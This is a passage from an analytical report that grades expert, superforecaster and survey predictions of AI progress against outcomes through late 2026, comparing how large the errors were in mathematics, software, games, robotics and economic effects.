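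Simon also gave dates for his predictions. In 1957 he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. His main evidence was a program that had proved several dozen known theorems of logic. By 1965 he expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Chess took forty years, and in 1985 machines could do only a small part of human work. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts from 1965 onwards, comparing them to claiming that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon. Dreyfus was right about Simon's timetable, but he also thought that strong chess depended on an intuitive grasp of the whole board that programs lacked, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program at MIT. Simon had expected machines to gain other human abilities soon after mastering chess,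 and Dreyfus had doubted that they could master chess without those abilities.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software for reading scans did improve, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that scores prominent predictions, lists this one as missed. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had reasoned from one part of the job to the whole job, which also includes deciding which scan a patient needs, advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

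Economists have made the opposite mistake. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, reviews several cases in which they assumed that future AI would be good at the same things as current AI. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation. Over the next decade, neural networks learned many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Economists then described AI as a "prediction machine" because the leading systems between 2012 and 2019 were good at prediction, but later systems could write and draw. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't mention answering questions, programming or mathematics.

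Erdil's most recent example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise American output by about 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by 15%, productivity rises by about 17.6%, and 0.046 × 0.176 gives a gain of roughly 0.8% for the whole economy. The arithmetic is sound if AI stays as it was in 2024, but Erdil objects that AI will be able to affect more tasks. The forecast runs until about 2034, so it hasn't failed yet, but Erdil's objection has already proved right for mathematics.

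### Mitchell's fallacies, and the trouble with famous cases

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* names four fallacies. The first, which fits Simon's prediction, is to assume that progress on a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Another is the use of "wishful mnemonics", words such as "read" and "understand" that make a program sound more capable than it is. For example, saying that software "reads" a scan makes it sound like a radiologist. A third is to assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain, which leaves out what people learn through their bodies.

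The remaining fallacy is the belief that what is easy for people is easy for AI and what is hard for people is hard for AI, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Unlike the others, this fallacy can cause errors in both directions, because it makes folding a shirt seem closer than it is and proving a theorem seem further away. Mitchell doesn't include the economists' habit of assuming that AI's strengths and weaknesses won't change, perhaps because she set out to explain why AI so often disappoints.

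Famous cases can show that a mistake happens, but not how common it is. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, had settled five forecasts as of September 2026, and only one had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. The successful forecast concerned one ability, while most of the failed ones concerned tasks that require many, as the direction hypothesis predicts. But by its own description, the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold. People rarely remember a cautious forecast whose predicted date was too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a broader set of recent forecasts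 and found mostly the opposite error.

### The 2016 survey

A survey avoids much of this problem because the researchers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. Each of the survey's 32 milestones went to a random group of 24 to 52 respondents. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

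Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when AI milestones would become feasible. Some respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a certain number of years. The two formats should produce the same dates, but the second usually produced later ones.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance (first format) | Years to a 50% chance (formats combined) |
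|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 10 | 8.2 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 | 11.8 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 35 | 33.8 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 50 | 43.4 |

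The forecasts are coarse. In the first format, 15 of the 32 medians are exactly ten years, which suggests many respondents chose a round number for a task that seemed neither close nor remote. The only longer medians are for proving theorems, winning the Putnam, writing a bestselling novel or story (30 years) and translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text (20 years). All four are intellectual feats that few people can manage. Outrunning the world's fastest runners is also beyond nearly everyone, but respondents gave it only ten years. They seem to have used human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty mainly when the task involved thinking.

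### Did respondents get the order right?

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's milestones in February 2023 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By his count, ten milestones had been met, while respondents had expected about nine.

He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for a milestone met and 0 for one that wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore first gave the respondents a score of 0.19. He later changed his verdict on two milestones, StarCraft and explaining moves in a game, and his current figure is 0.21. The score would have been worse if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long (0.27) or had been divided by 1.5 (0.29). As of early 2023,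 there was therefore little sign that the respondents had generally misjudged the pace of progress.

Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, so that the forecast for poker might be assigned to laundry, for example. The score rose to 0.31, and he concluded that respondents had some idea which areas would progress fastest.

This conclusion rests on a single shuffle that scored unusually badly. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which left 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The average score over all possible shuffles of these numbers is 0.27, so the respondents' advantage over an average shuffle is only a little over half their advantage over his. The advantage comes from the eight milestones rounded to 50% or 90%. Four of them had been met, compared with six of the other 24. Chance alone would produce four or more about 19% of the time.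 Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. Respondents may have known something about which milestones were more likely, but Levermore's results are weak evidence of it.

### The milestones in December 2026

Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Many more milestones can be checked now, more than ten years after the survey. The table covers half of them and uses the medians from the first format. "Too late" means respondents gave a date later than the real one.

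| Group | Milestone | Median wait (years) | What happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | Simple Python programs | 10 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | 5 years too late (disputed) |
| | Transcribing speech in a noisy place | 10 | OpenAI's Whisper, 2022 | 4 years too late |
| | Open-ended factual questions | 10 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 to 4 years too late |
| | A good school history essay | 7 | GPT-4, 2023 | About right |
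| | Telephone banking | 6 | Still unreliable in 2025 | Too early (disputed) |
| Mathematics | Putnam competition | 35 | A DeepSeek model, 2025 | 25 years too late |
| | Theorems for top journals | 50 | Several models, 2026 | 40 years too late |
| Games | World Series of Poker | 3 | Pluribus, 2019 | About right |
| | All Atari games | 10 | Agent57, 2020 | 6 years too late (disputed) |
| | Any new computer game, at novice level | 10 | GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | About right (disputed) |
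| | StarCraft 2 | 5 | AlphaStar fell short, 2019 | Too early (disputed) |
| | Angry Birds | 4 | Not met by February 2023 | Too early |
| | Go, with no more practice than a human | 8.5 | No clear public result | Too early (disputed) |
| Physical tasks | Laundry | 5.5 | Robots still slower than shop staff in 2025 | At least 2 years too early |
| | 5 km race | 10 | A half-marathon robot, 2026 | About right |
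| | Any Lego set | 10 | No clear public result | Not yet settled |

Most forecasts put text and code milestones a few years too late. The Python milestone is disputed because the survey described a system given only a specification and some examples of lists being sorted, while Codex had seen many sorting programs in training. Telephone banking is the exception. That milestone required a system to handle "many one-off tasks", such as ordering a replacement card, without annoying customers more than a person would. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot. The reversal suggests that the job required more than fluent language, though it doesn't show what a top laboratory could have built.

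Forecasts about mathematics have been wrong by the largest margin by far. In November 2025, a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. In 2026, AI systems produced publishable theorems.

The results for games are hard to interpret. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the standard test set, but hundreds of other Atari games exist, and Levermore counted the milestone as unmet. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft players, but the milestone required beating the best players using only video of the screen. For Go, the verdict depends on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. The first format gave a date in early 2025, but the combined figure of 17.6 years gives one around 2034. The milestones concern what a laboratory could do if it tried, and the biggest laboratories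 turned to language models after 2019, so some apparent failures may only mean that nobody tried.

Among the physical tasks, laundry was clearly harder than respondents thought, but their ten-year forecast for the 5 km race was almost exactly right. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has.

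No single correction would fix these forecasts. Halving every forecast wait would correct the one for Python, but it would still put publishable theorems in 2041, and it would move laundry, which was already forecast too early, to early 2019. The speed hypothesis therefore can't explain the record on its own. The order of the forecasts also looks less accurate now than it did to Levermore. Two of the three milestones that respondents expected last have been met, while laundry, among the eight they expected soonest, was met later than forecast, if at all.

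It is harder to say what does explain the errors. The number of abilities a milestone requires predicts them poorly. Telephone banking fits the direction hypothesis, but routinely finding and proving new theorems seems to require several abilities, and that forecast was the most pessimistic of all. Whether success can be checked, which Toner asks about, is a better predictor. A computer can check programs and many proofs, and those forecasts were too late. StarCraft doesn't fit this pattern, though, because success at it is just as easy to check. How hard a task is for humans also predicts the largest errors, since respondents expected the longest waits for rare intellectual feats. These explanations were all proposed after the fact, and the two mathematical milestones reflect the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

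### Mathematics: from 2054 to 2026

Later surveys give a sharper test because respondents had already seen ChatGPT, yet they still put research-level mathematics decades away. According to VentureBeat, respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey that repeated the question in December 2024. Todd reports a median date of about 2054.

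In September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day and explained the certification in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

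Whether the AI or the mathematician solved the problem could be disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results involved less human guidance. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Even if only results with less human guidance count, the 2023 forecast for publishable theorems was about twenty years too late, and the 2016 forecast was more than thirty years too late.

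These dates also allow a test of the speed hypothesis within a single survey, which shows that respondents were far more wrong about mathematics than about AI as a whole. In October 2023 they expected a solution to a Millennium-type problem to take 27 years, and it took just under three, about a ninth as long. In the same survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 24 years. If they had been wrong only about the general pace, that milestone should also have arrived in a ninth of the expected time, around the middle of 2026, but it hasn't. In November 2026, even the AI system with the best score on the Remote Labor Index still did worse than a professional on most freelance projects.

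The mathematical forecasts also count against a simple version of this report's central worry, because forecasters would have done better here by assuming that strength in one area carried over to another. Todd, who had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, had expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new ideas. But success at competition mathematics was a good predictor of success at research mathematics. Forecasters can therefore err by expecting too much unevenness within a field as well as too little between fields.

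### Every task by 2047, but every job by 2116

The surveys also asked about AI as a whole. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report results from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2778 in 2023. Their main milestone, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second milestone, *full automation of labor*, is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

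The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because occupations are made up of tasks. If anything, HLMI should come later, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance of every task (HLMI) | 50% chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation was 69 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different people answered the two questions: 1,714 estimated when HLMI would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation would. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to how the questions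 were framed.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap. The other difference seems a more likely explanation. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to go. They therefore had the hardest cases in mind when they gave a date for full automation, while the HLMI group had only the phrase "every task" to go on.

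Both milestones are conjunctive, so in the five-ability model each arrives when the slowest ability does. People who had just named a job that would be slow to automate may have given a date close to that. People asked about "every task" may have thought of AI's general level instead, and so given a date closer to that of a typical ability. If so, these AI researchers were themselves making the uniform-capability assumption.

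Other answers support this reading. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far AI had come towards human-level performance in their own research area, and extrapolated that the median area would reach human level in 19 years, only five years before HLMI. Respondents' dates for single tasks varied widely, which makes five years seem too short for all the other areas to catch up. They gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website by 2028, but put a Millennium-type solution 27 years away. That is three years after their date for HLMI, although HLMI includes the ability to solve such problems. The mismatch was larger in 2016. Respondents expected HLMI in 45 years, but those who had studied in Europe, Asia and North America each put the automation of AI researchers' jobs at least 80 years away.

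There are other possible explanations. The word "occupation" may bring to mind licences, unions and customers who prefer a person, even though the survey asked respondents to ignore adoption. Small changes in format also shift the answers to all these questions. In 2023 the HLMI group expected a 17-year wait when asked for a year and a 34-year wait when asked for a probability. A future survey could separate these explanations by putting the same list of jobs before the HLMI question. If the date for "every task" then moved into the next century, the list would be the explanation.

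The later date isn't necessarily more accurate, because people who picture the hardest job may overestimate how long it will take, as they did with theorems. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers to both questions and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a reasonable summary of what researchers said, but a single curve hides how much the answers to the two questions differ.

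### How the forecasts changed

If respondents had learned from their errors, later surveys should have given earlier dates for mathematics and code, and later dates for laundry and similar tasks. The forecasts changed little at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and found no significant change in the HLMI date since 2016. It also reports that the combined forecast of those who answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076.

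Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The dates for specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 of 32 becoming earlier and 11 later. ChatGPT seems to have changed respondents' expectations for AI in general much more than their expectations for the particular tasks it affected. Most of the comparable task dates had moved later since 2016, partly because Grace and colleagues kept all the old milestones on the list, including any that AI had already reached, and respondents continued to give them future dates.

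### What the surveys say about risk

In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Respondents had to assume that HLMI exists, so they were judging an AI with no weaknesses relative to people. Their answers don't cover what an uneven system might do before HLMI exists.

Three other questions were about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, without mentioning HLMI. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, and the 10% was for a question that mentioned humans' inability to control AI. Leaving out HLMI barely changed the typical answer. Respondents may have thought that only very general systems could cause such a catastrophe, or they may have pictured a general system even when the question didn't describe one, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

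When asked which dangers deserved concern over the next thirty years, respondents expressed the most concern about those that require fewer abilities. Of those who answered, 86% felt substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information, 79% about the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI with badly set goals ranked lower. This ranking doesn't suggest that researchers overlook harms that require only one or two abilities, but it mixes how likely a danger is with how bad it would be. The surveys also collected dates for abilities but not for dangers, so they can't show directly whether researchers expected dangers that require several abilities at once too early.

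## Scored forecasts: were the errors the same size in every domain?

The researcher surveys mostly asked about dates decades away. Forecasts for the next year or two are a closer test of the speed hypothesis, because the same people often forecast several abilities at once. If they misjudged only the pace of AI, their errors should be about the same size in every domain.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a prize contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They were close on recognising actions in video (73% forecast, 75% actual) and slightly too optimistic about classifying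 deliberately altered images (70% forecast, 67% actual). Holding up against an opponent, which is among the features Toner expects to cause trouble, was the only ability that improved more slowly than forecast, and the miss was small.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament again underestimated AI progress on MATH. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI went on to achieve on MATH, on two tests of knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given an average of 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal alone, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

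The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did. But all four AI questions were about mathematics or text, so the tournament can't show whether forecasters would have made the same mistake about other abilities.

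### LEAP and Todd's scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming-contest benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

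That result is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems, each worth nearly seven points. A reader noted under the report that the four leading models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model's time horizon at that success rate was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

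Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts in October 2026. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with answers a computer can check, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. He had predicted higher scores than most of the panel on both tests. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track.

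Forecasts about the economy were closer. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and total output by now.

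LEAP's experts don't appear to treat AI's strength at software as a sign that its other abilities are close behind. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2030, and their median for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 20-year gap may prove too wide, whereas assuming uniform capability would tend to make it too narrow.

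### One group, one year, seven questions

The AI Digest survey allows a cleaner comparison between domains. Around the start of 2025, 421 people made predictions about the end of that year. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The last column below divides the actual change by the change the median respondent expected, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

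| Question | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
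| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Doubling every expected change would improve the forecast for Cybench but would put the forecast for SWE-bench above 100%. Toner's features don't explain the differences either. A computer can check success equally well on both benchmarks, yet AI beat the forecast on Cybench and fell short of it on SWE-bench.

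Some of the errors have little to do with AI's abilities. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because these would suggest skill at cyber attacks. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. But even from that figure, the many respondents who expected revenue to double or triple would have predicted at most about $19 billion. OSWorld's designers changed most of its tasks during the year, which makes its scores hard to compare.

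The accurate forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, which moved forecasters from underestimating the eventual result to overestimating it. The median of the forecasts made before that news was around 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% too high.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For most benchmarks, the ranges contained the answer about that often (87% of the time for SWE-bench, 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench). For revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time. Respondents who expected very capable AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest on the benchmarks.

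### *AI 2027*, graded by metric

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost anyone on LEAP did, and most of its numerical predictions have come true late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% using preliminary data. The 65% figure depends on how they combine the metrics. For the same data, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

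The separate metrics vary much more:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- The 80% time horizon on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central path in the authors' model. A graph they originally published contained an error, and measured against that, the pace was 0.66.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
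- In the scenario, leading companies reached valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
- AI sped up research on AI software much less than predicted.

The result for research is the least certain, because nobody can observe the speedup directly. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that research scored only 17% for pace mostly because the authors have lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025.

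Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the overall figure to project future dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later once they allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. This projection assumes the speed hypothesis. If progress varies across the metrics as much as it did in 2025, the abilities that AI research needs most could be well ahead of or behind the average.

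### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the 50%-success time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by year end, but Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, and put the 80th percentile at 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

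The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. At least some of the time, the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. The January median would hold only if the horizon doubled just once more in ten months. The new forecast requires about three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. That forecast may never be scored, though, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

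The underestimate was concentrated in one kind of software work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports that several models released around the turn of 2026 exceeded expectations, and its revised forecast singles out software tasks whose results are easy to check. A few months earlier, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had instead cut the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. These forecasters follow AI closely, yet a few model releases reversed the direction of their revisions.

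### Litt's forecast that mathematics would stay uneven

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made forecasts about unevenness. In March 2025 he bet at 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, without human help, papers as good as the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, he still put his chance of losing at about 25% or slightly higher.

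Litt described AI as strong at proving inequalities, where data are plentiful and writing code helps, and weak in algebraic geometry and number theory. He thought that mathematical skill has many dimensions, and that a model, like a mathematician, would be good at some problems and bad at others. Benchmarks could hide this unevenness, because a person who doesn't know a useful intermediate result has to reason their way to it, whereas a model may reproduce it from the literature it was trained on. A person who matched the models' scores on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models were not. Epoch AI had some evidence for this view. Google's Gemini did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge or longer calculations, but not on problems that their writers rated as more creative.

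Daniel Litt expected AI to solve no Millennium problem on its own within ten years, and put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis in that time at about 15%. The following month, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He had conceded it by August, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results followed in September and November.

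Litt wasn't unusually cautious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question about Millennium problems. Their median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.

The Riemann result doesn't strictly refute Litt's forecast about Millennium problems, since he was speaking of AI working alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it unaided. The Navier–Stokes result is a better test of that forecast. But the Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, one of the two fields in which Litt had called AI weak ten months earlier. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude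 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that one could previously ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. The Riemann result answers that suspicion, because people had named the problem in advance.

Litt's description of the models may have been accurate in January, but he was wrong to expect the pattern to last. Part of the pattern may still hold, because the signs of progress he was looking for included new definitions, interesting conjectures and new theories, and a proof of an old conjecture needn't contain any of these. Marcus remarks that nobody has yet drawn general lessons about mathematics from the Riemann proof.

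### The errors by domain

AI has also improved at forecasting, and predictions of that improvement were about right. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated the trend and predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in about six months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots that summer by only 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The 2026 margin was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

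The table uses "too late" for a forecast that AI beat and "too early" for one it fell short of.

| Domain | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved mathematics | A Millennium-type solution around 2054 (researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 | About 27 years too late |
| Mathematics with known answers | 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 (Todd) | 94% in September 2026 | More than 3 years too late |
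| Contest programming | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030 (LEAP experts) | 33% around the end of 2025 | About 5 years too late |
| Long software tasks | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | About 7 months too late |
| Security contests | 62% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 82% | Too late, 174% of the expected gain |
| Computer use | 60% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 72.6% | Too late, 135% of the expected gain |
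| Fixing software | 88% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 80.9% | Too early, 56% of the expected gain |
| Speeding up AI research | Rising help from AI during 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Much less, by the authors' estimate | Too early |
| Predicting world events | Parity with the best people around early 2027 | No significant gap in summer 2026 | About right |
| Use at work | 4% of tasks by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | About 30% too low |
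| Revenue | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 | At least 5 months too late |
| Jobs and output | Little effect by now (most forecasters) | Little effect | Right |
| Public concern | 2% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 0.6% | Too high, 11% of the expected rise |

Most of the forecasts expected progress to be slower than it was, so forecasters probably underestimated the general pace. But the errors range from a few months to decades, and some forecasts expected progress too soon. Part of that range comes from how far ahead the forecasts looked, since only a forecast for a distant year, such as 2054, can be wrong by decades. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem, and its errors still differed by domain.

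These results modestly support the direction hypothesis. AI exceeded most forecasts about a single well-defined ability, while outcomes that need many abilities together, such as a large effect on jobs or much faster AI research, came no sooner than expected. The five-ability model produces the same pattern when forecasters both underestimate the pace of progress and ignore unevenness. SWE-bench is an exception, since two groups overestimated AI's performance on it. Forecasts of little effect are also easy to get right over a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change.

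### Other explanations for the pattern

Todd attributes his early errors mainly to the faster trend that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. That explanation also fits Cotra's January forecast well. Redwood Research's writer estimated that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 65 hours by the end of 2026, which accounts for more than half of the revision from 24 to 100 hours. But a general speedup doesn't explain why AI systems did worse than forecast at fixing software and better than forecast in security contests.

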